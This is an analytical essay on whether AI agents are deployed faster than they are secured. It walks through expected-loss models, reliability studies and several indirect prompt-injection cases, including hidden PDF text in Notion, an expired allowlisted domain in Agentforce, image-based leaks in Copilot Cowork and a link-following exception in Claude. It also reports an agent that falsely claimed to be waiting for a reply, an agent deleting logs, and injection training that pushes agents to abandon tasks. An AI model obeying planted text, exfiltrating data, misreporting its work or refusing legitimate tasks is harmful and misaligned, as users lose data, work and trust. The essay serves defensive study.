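# Has the Move from Chat-Only Language Models to AI Agents Outpaced Security Engineering?

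## From chat assistants to agents, and the claim that security lags behind

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that it can take actions and react to their results without a person directing each step. Agents send email, edit files, run code, browse websites and buy things. They grew out of chat assistants such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022 and which at first could only answer in text. By the autumn of 2026, tens of millions of people were using agents every week, and some security specialists held that companies had moved from chat assistants to agents faster than they had learned to secure them. The security writer Rod Trent (2026) makes this claim in *We Are Building AI Agents Faster Than We Can Secure Them*. Whether it is true depends partly on facts about attacks and defences, and partly on what is being compared.

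### How text becomes action

A language model takes in text and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary (a word or a piece of one) comes next. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A few hundred repetitions produce a few paragraphs. To make a chat assistant, developers train the model further on examples and ratings of good answers, until the likely continuation of a question is a helpful reply. The assistant outputs only text, so a person has to copy and run any harmful command it writes before that command can take effect.

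A tool call uses the same mechanism. The developer adds a list of tools to the model's input, with each tool's name, description and required values. An email tool, for example, requires a recipient, a subject and a body. When a tool would help, the model writes a short request in a fixed format instead of prose. The surrounding software detects the request, carries it out using whatever passwords and permissions the software holds, and adds the result to the model's input as text. The model never connects to the mail server itself. Ordinary program code carries out or refuses each request, so engineers can use that code to set limits that hold whatever the model writes. Connectors link this software to outside services such as calendars and shops, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard that Anthropic published in November 2024.

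An agent repeats this until the job is done. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, which announces a wider release of its personal agent, Dots, gives an everyday example. The agent finds that a TV the user bought a few weeks ago now sells for $300 less, checks the store's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Such a job could run as follows. The user has told the agent to look for savings on recent purchases, and this instruction goes into the model's input with the list of tools. The model writes a brief plan to find receipts, look up current prices, and act on large differences. It then writes a tool call to search the user's mailbox, and the software adds the receipt for the TV to the model's input. The model writes a second call to fetch the store's product page, which shows the lower price, and a third to fetch the refund policy. It drafts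 a request and writes a call to submit it, but the software first pauses to ask the user to approve this one action. The user agrees, the software submits the request, and the store's confirmation comes back as text. The model then writes a closing message with no tool call, which ends the loop.

Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of how engineers build agents, give the loop a mathematical form. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $O_t$, which covers only part of the state of the world, and updates its memory:

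$$M_t = \mu(M_{t-1}, O_t, Z_{t-1}, E_{t-1})$$

Here $Z_{t-1}$ is the previous plan and $E_{t-1}$ is the feedback from the previous action. The model then draws a new plan $Z_t$ from a probability distribution that depends on the memory and the observation. It draws an action $A_t$ from a second distribution, which depends on the plan and the memory. The action changes the world, which returns feedback $E_t$, and the cycle repeats.

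The user's instruction and the store's web page both end up in $M_t$, and every later action depends on both. This allows prompt injection, an attack in which the model obeys text that it should have treated as data. Plans and actions are also drawn from a distribution, so an agent can handle the same request differently each time. Trent points out that conventional auditing assumes fairly stable paths through a system, so a single review of an agent proves less than a single review of an ordinary program.

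### What security engineering covers

Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, a standard work since 2001, describes the field as building systems that stay dependable in the face of malice, error or mischance. People often confuse it with reliability and alignment. In the TV refund example, reliability is whether the agent finds the right receipt and fills in the form correctly. Alignment is whether the agent aims at what people want. An agent that invented a defect in the TV to make the refund more likely might be very reliable but badly aligned. Security engineering deals with how much damage can follow if somebody hides instructions on the product page, or if the agent goes wrong while it has free access to a mailbox. The concerns overlap because a mistaken agent and a hijacked one do damage through the same permissions, so one limit can restrain both.

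However, a success rate that would please a product manager may not satisfy a security engineer. In September 2025 *The Economist* suggested that AI engineers should learn from the Victorians, who overbuilt their bridges because they could not trust their iron. Simon Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a collection of entries from the software developer's blog, agreed with most of the argument but thought it wrong for security. "In application security, 99% is a failing grade", he wrote, because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%. This is probably too strict as a universal rule, since even a leaky defence has some value if it makes attacks slow and expensive.

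Discussions of agents often draw on three older ideas from security. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and systems a program can reach. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* that Meta's agent Muse, for example, gives each user a separate virtual machine. Least privilege is the rule that a program or person gets only the access the current task needs. OpenAI's *release notes* (2026) describe an example in Wallet, a payment feature that gives the agent a substitute credential and hides the real card details from it. Defence in depth means using several independent protections, so that an attacker who gets past one still faces the next.

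### From plug-ins to personal agents

The shift took about three and a half years. In March 2023 OpenAI announced plug-ins for ChatGPT, which let the model call selected outside services to look up flights or order groceries. In October 2024 Anthropic released a test version of "computer use", in which the model reads screenshots and issues mouse and keyboard actions. Developers no longer had to build a separate tool for each program, because the model could operate any program shown on a screen. Arunkumar and colleagues see computer use and MCP as part of a general move away from fixed, purpose-built calls.

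Coding agents followed in 2025. Anthropic previewed Claude Code in February, and OpenAI first released its own coding agent, Codex, in April. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, a group of OpenAI staff and academics, give these dates in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, their study of Codex usage. Both agents run commands on real machines, but their first users were programmers, who had some idea of what a command might do.

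In 2026 agents reached the general public. Peter Steinberger's OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people control through their messaging apps. Early in the year, when it was two months old, Willison noted that it had over 114,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. (Stars are bookmarks, so they measure interest better than use.) On 9 July OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, which gathers material across a user's apps and files and turns it into documents, spreadsheets and presentations (Android Authority, *OpenAI launches an AI agent built to automate your entire job*, 2026). On 8 September Meta launched Muse, which books, buys and negotiates for its users. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes it as "a secure, private personal AI agent". Three weeks later OpenAI unveiled Dots, which *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* (Forlini, 2026) describes as a direct rival to Muse.

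OpenAI first offered Dots only to subscribers to its expensive Pro plan. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Ortiz (*Dots opens up*, 2026) that the feature needed a lot of computing power and that a limited release would help OpenAI and its users learn how people use it. About two months later, on 2 December, OpenAI extended Dots to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide and switched it on by default for its Enterprise customers. Ortiz reported that the same update let the agent sign in to websites with passwords from a password manager.

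The user numbers come almost entirely from the companies, and they do not all measure the same thing. For Codex alone, Fortune (2026) gave OpenAI's figure of more than 1.6 million weekly users in early March, and OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) put it above 5 million on 2 June. Later figures add ChatGPT Work. The two products together passed 10 million weekly users by 21 July, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026), and 35 million by the end of September, according to a Chinese news report, 新浪网's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). That is roughly a twenty-two-fold rise in seven months, though some of it comes from adding a second product. Even so, 35 million is only about 3% of the 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users reported in OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026).

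Mark Zuckerberg said in Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up a Muse agent in a month and a half. About a quarter of them, or some 2.5 million people, used it on any given day. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* drew on internal data from around the start of October, which showed that a little over 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week. Active use was therefore well below the 10 million sign-ups. Shopping is the most common use, with an average purchase above $200, followed by linking to services such as email and calendars.

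User counts also don't measure how much work each person delegates to agents. Johnston and colleagues found that more than 10% of Codex users run three or more agents at once at some point in a week. The share of individual users who had submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold between the start and middle of 2026. Longer tasks presumably involve more tool calls between human checks. By June, about 20% of Codex users were knowledge workers outside software development, and OpenAI said this group was growing more than three times as fast as developers.

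### The argument and its disputants

The case that security has fallen behind comes in several versions. Set out in steps, it runs roughly like this:

1. Tools multiply consequences. An error that would once have been a bad answer becomes a sent email, a deleted file or a payment.
2. Agents are unreliable. They make mistakes on ordinary tasks, and outsiders can redirect them with planted text.
3. Existing safeguards leave gaps. Training, filters, permission prompts and sandboxes each stop some harmful actions and let others through.
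4. Developers know all this and release agents anyway.
5. Therefore the deployment of agents has outpaced security engineering.

The argument depends on premise 3 more than it seems to. If the software around the model reliably confined it, even a very erratic agent would do little harm, and premises 1 and 2 would be true but not alarming. Premise 4 concerns what developers know, which affects whether they are to blame and whether more information would change their behaviour. Security could lag behind deployment even if every developer were unaware of it. The premises also don't fully establish the conclusion, because premises 1 to 3 describe a single moment, while "outpaced" compares two rates, or else implies a standard of acceptable risk that is missing from the premises. A defender of agents could accept premises 1 to 4 and answer that the benefits are worth the losses, as most people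 would say of cars.

Trent asserts the conclusion outright and calls the gap between a working demonstration and provable safety in production "wider and growing faster". Willison predicted that 2026 would bring a coding-agent security disaster on the scale of the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, though he has said he would dearly like to be wrong. The most direct challenge comes from Anthropic, which reported in August 2026 that none of 720 prompt-injection attempts had succeeded against its newest models when a second, automated check reviewed their actions. Zuckerberg likewise told investors that Meta had built "state-of-the-art privacy and security" into Muse, but he was promoting the company on an earnings call and gave no test results there. Adenike Cosgrove (2026), in *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*, argues that the problem is not new because agents amplify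 existing risks through the access they inherit. Her argument is compatible with most of premise 1. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries wrote jointly, takes a position between these views. It treats agents as IT systems that established principles can protect, but finds the tools and standards for doing so immature.

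### Three meanings of "outpaced"

Some of this disagreement is about facts, and some arises because people have different claims in mind.

The strongest claim is that no adequate defence exists for the agents companies have already shipped. Testing this claim requires adaptive attacks, which testers revise in response to the particular defence they face. Results from a fixed list of old attacks are much weaker evidence, because real attackers can try something else. The agent must also remain useful during the test, since a defence could otherwise pass by removing all the agent's tools. If one design repeatedly passed such tests, run by people with no stake in the result, that would be strong evidence against the claim. The conclusion also depends on what counts as adequate. A defence that stops 99% of attacks fails by Willison's standard, but it might satisfy a card company that budgets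 for fraud.

A second claim is that exposure grows faster than protection. This can be true even while every individual agent gets safer. Suppose that the number of users rises twenty-two-fold, attackers make the same number of attempts per user, and better defences cut the attack success rate (the share of attempts that work) from 10% to 1%. Each user is then ten times safer, but the total number of successful attacks still more than doubles. The attack figures here are invented, but the growth in users is about what OpenAI reported between March and September 2026. Testing the claim properly would require two data series over the same months. One would track exposure, covering users, permissions and the length of unsupervised tasks. The other would track protection, using measures such as attack success rates under comparable testing or losses per thousand users. Exposure is fairly well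 documented, but evidence on protection is much patchier, so confident statements about the gap, in either direction, deserve some suspicion.

Companies or their customers may also be leaving good defences unused. The relevant evidence includes default settings, surveys of how organisations configure their agents, and investigations of whether a known control would have stopped an incident. Trent leans this way when he writes that the controls that reduce damage "are not novel". He cites a Cisco report in which a large majority of organisations planned to deploy agents and only a minority felt prepared to secure them, though feeling prepared is a weak proxy for being prepared. Some controls are available. When ChatGPT Work launched, SiliconANGLE reported that administrators could restrict the agent's browser, plug-ins and connected tools. In June 2026 OpenAI also began offering individual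 users an optional Lockdown Mode, which limits the outgoing network requests that could carry stolen data away. OpenAI's head of information security, Dane Stuckey, said that it was "not meant for everyone" because it removes some functionality. Willison welcomed it and inferred that the default settings do not robustly protect against a determined data thief.

These claims call for different remedies. If no defence exists, the remedy is research, and perhaps holding back the riskiest uses until it succeeds. If exposure is growing faster than protection, slower or narrower releases would help even with today's technology. If defences exist but go unused, the remedy is better defaults, or rules and liability that make people switch them on. More than one claim can be true at once, for different threats. For example, a substitute payment credential protects a card number fairly well but doesn't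 help a user whose agent buys the wrong thing after reading a misleading web page.

### Whether the web and the cloud went the same way

Trent argues that the industry is repeating the security mistakes of earlier platforms, only faster. Early cloud customers, he writes, treated the infrastructure as somebody else's problem until the spread of poorly managed accounts forced them to confront it. Developers shipped programming interfaces with overly broad credentials until leaks became routine, and they quickly built software from other people's packages until attackers began planting malicious ones. Early insecurity is common in computing, however, and if every successful platform went through it, the lag in agents would look less reckless.

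The cloud comparison holds up well. Amazon opened its S3 storage service in 2006, and over the following years customers repeatedly exposed private files by setting their storage to public. The remedy was well understood, but Amazon did not start blocking public access by default on all new storage until April 2023. This is a clear case of defences that existed but went unused, and it suggests that such gaps can close, slowly, once providers change their default settings.

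The early web is a closer but less comforting comparison. In 1998 a hacker magazine published the first widely known description of SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into an ordinary form field and the website's database runs it. Prompt injection takes its name from this attack. Website developers were eventually able to prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never treated the text as a command, though many sites neglected this fix for years. Language models have no equivalent, because they receive instructions and data as one stream of tokens, and training them to tell the two apart has reduced the problem without eliminating it. Anyone who expects agents to become tolerably secure as the web did therefore assumes either that someone will find a way to separate instructions from data inside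 the model or that limits in the surrounding software can serve the same purpose.

Agents have also spread faster than web shops and cloud storage, which took years to reach a mass public and so gave defenders time to learn from small disasters before large ones were possible. Muse reached 10 million sign-ups within six weeks of launch. Zuckerberg said that in its first week Meta had to work with the payment company Stripe to raise credit limits because people were buying more through their agents than expected.

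## How tool access multiplies the consequences of a mistake

Because an agent acts without waiting for a person, it can carry out many mistakes before anybody notices. How much damage a system's mistakes do depends on four quantities, which multiply into an expected loss:

$$L = N \times p \times (1 - c) \times D$$

Here $N$ is the number of actions, $p$ is the share that are harmful, $c$ is the share of harmful actions that a person or program catches or undoes in time, and $D$ is the average damage from each remaining harmful action.

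### A worked example

Take some invented figures for a chat assistant, an agent with broad access, and the same agent after its developers have limited that access.

| | $N$ | $p$ | $c$ | $D$ | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant | 1,000 answers | 1% | 95% | $100 | $50 |
| Agent, broad access | 20,000 actions | 0.1% | 50% | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Agent, limited access | 20,000 actions | 0.1% | 95% | $100 | $100 |

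The agent's error rate is a tenth of the chat assistant's, but its expected loss is 200 times as high. It acts twenty times as often, its harmful actions are ten times as likely to go uncaught, and each uncaught one does ten times as much damage.

The agent in the last row runs the same model and makes just as many mistakes. Its developers might have capped payments, kept deleted files for a month and held outgoing emails for ten minutes. To get the loss down to $100 by improving the model alone, they would have to cut $p$ from one action in a thousand to one in 100,000. Permissions and reversibility can therefore matter more than the error rate. These safeguards also limit the agent's usefulness, which the formula leaves out. For example, an agent with a low payment cap can't pay a large invoice.

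A lost confirmation can lead an agent to repeat an action. For example, an agent submits a payment, the connection drops before the reply arrives, and the agent cannot tell whether the payment went through. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026), a study of how agents fail on long tasks, cites a benchmark in which retrying duplicated the action in 53% of trials. In another benchmark cited there, developers cut duplicates from 28% to 4% by attaching a unique key to every request, which let the receiving service ignore repeats.

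Averages hide rare disasters, however. $D$ is $1,000 whether every uncaught mistake costs $1,000 or 999 in 1,000 cost nothing and the other costs $1 million. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores an agent's safety in much the same way, using the probability of a violation times its average severity. The paper leaves this score out of its overall reliability index so that good behaviour elsewhere cannot mask an occasional catastrophe.

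### Long tasks and compounding errors

Most agent tasks take many steps, and one bad step can spoil the result. If each step succeeds independently with probability $s$, an agent completes $n$ steps without error with probability $s^n$. At 99.5% per step and 50 steps:

$$0.995^{50} \approx 0.78$$

An agent that errs once in 200 steps makes at least one error in about 22% of 50-step tasks. Beyond 138 steps, a run is more likely to contain an error than not. If the agent errs once in 400 steps instead, a small improvement in accuracy per step, that threshold doubles to about 277 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues for this reason that slow progress on short tests can hide fast progress in the length of task a model can complete.

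In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) found roughly this pattern in experiments and projected a 24% success rate for hundred-step tasks, which implies succeeding at about 98.6% of steps. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a version for real tasks that assumes a constant risk of failure for every minute a person would need. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would then reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 20 minutes.

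These models are inaccurate when errors are correlated. An agent that misreads its instructions at the start may get every later step wrong. In the extreme case, 99.5% of runs contain no errors and every step is wrong in the other 0.5%, so the 78% estimate for error-free runs is much too low. The expected number of harmful actions is still $N \times p$, but they are concentrated in a few very bad runs instead of spread across many slightly bad ones. Some evidence supports this pattern. *World Model Science* (2026) reports that errors in long runs cluster in time and form cascades of limited size. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, concludes that runs tend either to go well or to fail badly, and that researchers cannot yet reliably predict which.

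The formula $s^n$ also counts a run as spoiled even if the agent repairs its error. Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect of repairs with a simple model. Each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and an unrepaired error has a 5% chance per step of becoming a permanent failure. With no repairs, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If the agent has a 25% chance per step of repairing an error, about 60% survive.

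Models vary a good deal in how often they repair their own mistakes. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, recovered from only about 19% of its erroneous steps, and larger models presumably do better. Sinha and colleagues found that models make more mistakes when their input contains their earlier mistakes. Using a larger model did not eliminate this effect, but letting the model reason at length before answering reduced it.

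Wang and colleagues also used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A problem was flagged in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. These figures come only from failures, so they exclude runs that an agent rescued. Still, an error can persist for many turns. In one test run described in the paper, an agent in a simulated company needed to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for its remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

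It is also unclear whether the risk of failure rises or falls as a task goes on. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, has withdrawn the constant-risk model and now thinks that the risk falls. His evidence is a curve of success rates against task length. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, replies that this evidence is inconclusive because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve. Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. Zhao cites an analysis of data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task agents can complete. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, against about 60% expected if the runs were independent, which suggests that success depends heavily on the task. Zhao's own estimates lean against a falling risk, but they rest on assumptions that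 cannot be checked against METR's data.

### How reliable agents are when they repeat a task

A user cannot tell from a single success rate whether an agent will do the same thing tomorrow. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench, and ran each task five times. GAIA has 165 research questions that require browsing and handling files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and the team used the 26 tasks that an earlier audit had found free of errors. If an agent succeeds in a share $q$ of its runs at a task, its consistency on that task is $(2q-1)^2$, which is 1 for five identical outcomes, 0.36 for a four-to-one split and 0.04 for three-to-two.

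In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the top-ranked agent completes about 75% of tasks and has a consistency score of 0.83. This implies that it succeeds on some attempts and fails on others in 18% to 27% of tasks, which is close to the share in METR's data. A high consistency score does not mean an agent is competent. The weakest agent completes only 17% of tasks but scores 0.80, largely because it keeps failing the same ones.

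Over two years of model releases, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only a little. On GAIA, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Most models handled simulated outages well, but some did noticeably worse when the team reworded a request without changing its meaning. Recent models are better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they are no better at predicting which tasks they will fail. This lowers $c$, because an agent that cannot recognize its own bad actions will ask for help at the wrong moments. The team tested only one software setup per benchmark and no models released after mid-2026, so newer agents may do better.

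Agents that run for weeks vary at least as much. *ReLiveGym* (2026), which replays real events to such agents, reports that differences between runs of the same model in the same setup were the largest source of variation in scores on every task. In some runs the agent forgot its instructions or used up its budget before the end.

### Blast radius and the confused deputy

An agent's blast radius is the most damage it could do with the access it holds, whether it makes a mistake or somebody hijacks it. Developers often make it larger than the task requires. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's joint guidance with its Five Eyes partners gives the example of a calendar bot that can read everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the user who asked. RK (2026), in *AI agents are exposing a security gap between the data they read*, says developers do this because a key with broad access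 is the fastest way to get a demonstration working. RK would use an action's blast radius to decide whether it needs a person's approval, however confident the model sounds.

A large blast radius is especially dangerous when other people can steer the agent. In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler that had permission to write usage statistics to a protected directory. A user who had no permission to change the billing file in that directory asked the compiler to save output under that file's name, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. Hardy called this a confused deputy, meaning a trusted program that somebody tricks into using its access for a person who lacks it.

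The Five Eyes guidance describes a hypothetical organisation that lets an agent approve purchases and write to suppliers. To reduce friction, the organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and, with carefully worded requests, gets the agent to change contracts and approve payments. Every action appears in the logs under the agent's trusted identity, so the records look legitimate and the organisation is slow to notice.

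In the formula, the broad access raises $D$ and the normal-looking logs lower $c$. An attacker who can keep trying also raises $p$. A payment limit would reduce the damage but would not make the agent harder to fool. The attacker may also be an insider. In another of the guidance's scenarios, an employee outside the privileged IT group asks a software-update agent to install a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs, which it can do because it has write access to the whole file system.

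Reviewing permissions one at a time can miss part of the blast radius. Chu (2026) points out in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that actions the agent's owner has authorised separately can cause harm in combination. An agent may be allowed to read a customer's file and to send email, but it should not email the file to a stranger. For risks like this, $N$ should count sequences of actions, and $p$ should be the share of those sequences that do harm.

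### How errors spread between agents

Developers increasingly split a job among several agents, and each agent tends to accept what the others send. Wang and colleagues examined 59 failed runs of one such system, in which a manager agent assembles a team of specialists. In about a fifth of them, the manager had passed on the wrong task, so even flawless work by the specialists would have answered the wrong question. RK describes a case with higher stakes, in which one agent summarises an untrusted document and hands the summary to a second agent that can change a live system. The document's author then gains some influence over that system that nobody granted.

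The Five Eyes guidance describes a hypothetical case of how such a failure could grow. Agents that plan, search and act keep handing vague subtasks to one another until the system runs short of resources. Some begin to produce made-up results, which the next agents treat as true. One agent then picks a malicious tool, whose instructions compromise a second agent and spread through the group. Experiments support parts of this scenario. Wang and colleagues cite a study that injected faults into messages between agents across 29,000 runs. Only about 3% of tasks succeeded when agents worked in a chain or a hierarchy, compared with 53% when they were connected as equals and correct information could arrive by another route.

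Shared information also weakens checking. Suppose, using invented figures, that two checkers each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their misses are unrelated, only 1% of harmful actions get past both, and $c$ is 99%. If both read the same faulty record, the second might miss 80% of what the first missed. Then 8% get past both, and the expected loss is eight times higher. In a study of automated payment monitors that Wang and colleagues cite, every reliable way of fooling the monitors relied on a source of evidence that they shared. A second checker therefore helps much less than it seems to unless it examines evidence the first doesn't.

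### What the objections change

Chat assistants also do harm when people act on their bad answers. Rabanser and colleagues mention a New York City government chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. If users of the invented chat assistant caught only half of its harmful answers, and each uncaught one cost $1,000, its expected loss would be $5,000, and the agent's would be only twice as large. Accounting for this harm means using a lower $c$ and a higher $D$ for chat. The objection is strongest when people follow advice without checking it. When they do check, as programmers often do with suggested code, they catch many errors before those errors take effect. An agent that acts alone lacks that protection.

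Tools can also make an agent safer by letting it check its work. A coding agent can run tests, and a shopping agent can look up the order it placed. This lowers $p$ when the agent finds the error before acting, and raises $c$ when it can still undo the action. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that the value of self-correction depends on where the feedback comes from, and that merely asking a model to reconsider can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. A test result is better feedback than a second opinion from the same model. But in one experiment that Wang and colleagues cite, agents flagged 91% of explicit errors from faulty tools and only 59% of wrong values that looked plausible. Some actions, such as sending an email, also can't be undone when a later check finds a mistake.

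Better models do lower $p$, as the Princeton scores show. The second-ranked agent in the tracker breaks a rule in about 6% of tasks, and the tenth-ranked in about 16%. Their severity scores for those violations are almost the same (0.47 and 0.45), so in this pair the more capable agent does less harm mainly because it errs less often. RK says these problems all persist when a company swaps in a better model. That seems too strong, since a tenfold fall in $p$ cuts the expected loss tenfold if nothing else changes. But people give better agents longer tasks and more access, which raises $N$ and $D$.

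The last objection, from Cosgrove, is that agents inherit access problems organisations already had. A clerk with the procurement agent's login could do just as much damage in a single action, so $D$ is the same for both. They differ in $N$, $p$ and $c$. The agent works faster, and it may follow an instruction hidden in a supplier's message that would have prompted the clerk to phone and check. If Cosgrove is right, an organisation can remove much of an agent's blast radius before installing it by cleaning up the access rights it already grants. An agent that can only read public web pages and draft text for a person to review would multiply the consequences of a mistake very little. The first premise holds for agents with broad access and few ways to undo their actions, and weakens as developers remove that access.

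## How text that an agent reads can take control of it

An agent's error rate on ordinary tasks is a poor guide to how it behaves under attack. A shopping agent might misread one refund policy in a thousand by accident, but a dishonest seller who finds wording that makes the agent hand over a customer's address can put that wording on every page of the shop. Prompt injection therefore needs its own evidence. In the indirect form, the user is the victim of hostile text inside a web page, email or file that the agent fetches. This form matters most for agents because the attacker doesn't need access to the user's account. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, complains that people confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which users try to talk a model into breaking its developer's rules.

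### Why databases can separate commands from data

Website developers stop SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. In a customer search, the command has a blank where the surname will go. If a visitor types a command into the surname box, the database searches for a customer with that text as their surname instead of running it. The developer has chosen a function $f$, the visitor supplies a value $x$, and the database computes $f(x)$, so nothing in $x$ can change $f$.

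A language model has no such blank. It computes the probability of an action $a$ from everything in its input at once:

$$P(a \mid s, u, d)$$

Here $s$ is the developer's standing instructions, $u$ is the user's request and $d$ is the content that the agent has fetched. The surrounding software joins them into one sequence of tokens, using special tokens to mark where each begins. A mechanism called attention lets every token affect the model's computation at later tokens, so the fetched content can influence which task the model carries out as well as supply facts for it. Developers can train a model to give little weight to commands that follow a marker for fetched content, which makes the model less likely to obey them, but no code prevents it from doing so.

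Strict separation would also make agents less useful. Documents often contain instructions that the user wants the agent to follow, such as the steps for installing a program, whereas a database should never run a command found in a surname. Siu, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the same text can be a valid request or an attack, depending on who issued it. One of them went through all 45 injection tasks in AgentDojo and WASP, two collections of tests for agents, and found an innocent explanation for each. For example, sending somebody's passport and bank details to an outside address could be theft or part of a visa application.

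They conclude that there is a limit to how well filters can work when they judge text by its content. A plausible story is fairly weak support for this, since a filter could still be right most of the time if most such requests are attacks. The limit also applies only to filters that see the text alone. A check that considers who issued a command and what the user asked for has more information to use.

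### From a hostile document to stolen data

In September 2025 Abi Raghuram reported an attack on Notion 3.0, a new version of a workplace app whose agents could read a team's documents and search the web. As Willison described it at the time, the attacker hides white text on a white background in an innocent-looking PDF. When someone on the team asks the agent to summarize the PDF, the software extracts all the text, including the hidden part, and adds it to the model's input. The hidden text presents the theft of data as a routine step in the job.

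The model then writes a tool call to open the team's client list, and the software carries it out because the user has permission to see the list. In another tool call, the model sends the client data in a web search request to the attacker's server, which records it. The agent could still produce a decent summary of the PDF, and the user might never notice the theft.

Engineers could break this chain in several places. They could strip out hidden text, but an attacker could put the instruction in visible text near the end of the document, where people might not read it. They could train the model to ignore the planted instruction, which would work most of the time. Willison suggested that Notion stop its search tool from accepting web addresses. That would close this route whatever the model wrote, but Notion's agents could also connect to services such as Gmail and GitHub, which might offer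 other routes.

### The lethal trifecta

Notion's agent had all three parts of what Willison calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. He says an attacker can easily trick an agent with all three into leaking data, and that the only reliable protection is to remove one. By June 2025 he had listed 17 products in which researchers had found such leaks, beginning with ChatGPT in April 2023. The companies promptly fixed almost all of the leaks, usually by blocking the channel through which data could be sent out.

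The rule fits later leaks well, and Willison has collected many of them. Salesforce's Agentforce read sales enquiries that anybody could submit through a public web form, and it also had access to the company's other sales leads. Salesforce let its pages load images only from trusted domains, but one domain on its list had expired. Researchers registered the domain, planted instructions in an enquiry, and received the lead data in an image request.

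In May 2026 Willison described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork. The agent could email the user's own inbox without approval, and those emails could contain images that loaded from an outside server when the user opened the message. The image requests could send that server links for downloading the user's files.

Anthropic had designed Claude's web tool to guard against this threat. The tool could open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, so planted text could not make Claude invent an address containing private data. But the tool could also follow links on pages it had already fetched, an exception that Ayush Paul published in July 2026. Paul led Claude through a chain of links on a purpose-built site and extracted the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic said it had already found the flaw itself, and it removed the exception.

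All three companies had put some limit on outgoing messages, but each limit had a loophole. Checking for the trifecta is therefore harder than describing it, because an image, a link or an email to oneself can carry data out. These were demonstrations by researchers, so they prove that the leaks were possible but not that they were common.

### Attacks that steal nothing

Preventing an agent from sending data to an attacker protects the data but does little to prevent other harm. Siu and colleagues give the example of a research assistant that summarises a web page where somebody has posed as an administrator and ordered it to delete all the user's stored summaries. If the agent obeys, the user loses the summaries even though nothing is sent to the attacker. AgentDojo includes an attack that changes who receives a recurring payment, and WASP includes one that makes an outsider the owner of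 a software project.

Attackers can also use an agent to get into the user's computer. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* describes a demonstration against Claude Code and Codex in which researchers hid instructions in an open-source library. When a user asked only for a review of the library, a commonly recommended precaution, the agents could run malicious code on the user's machine.

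Some attackers may only want the agent to give a wrong answer. OpenAI's help page for Lockdown Mode, which limits outgoing requests, warns that a prompt injection could still make a response less accurate. For example, a planted review could lead an agent to recommend one TV over another, and it would be hard to distinguish from ordinary advertising.

Agents that keep a memory between sessions create another gap. Hostile text can enter the memory when the agent has no access to private data and take effect in a later session when it does. Siu and colleagues point out that tests that reset the agent after every task cannot detect this. The trifecta remains a good rule for data theft. For other harms, it is more useful to ask whether text from a stranger can lead to an action that the user cannot undo.

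### Training models to resist, and scanning what they read

*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes the usual way to make the model itself harder to fool. Developers run an automated tool that repeatedly attacks the agent, then retrain the agent on every injection that worked. In reinforcement learning, for example, they can reward the agent for finishing the user's task and penalise it for obeying the planted text. This training can make the agent too cautious, because it can also avoid the penalty by abandoning the user's task whenever a document looks suspicious.

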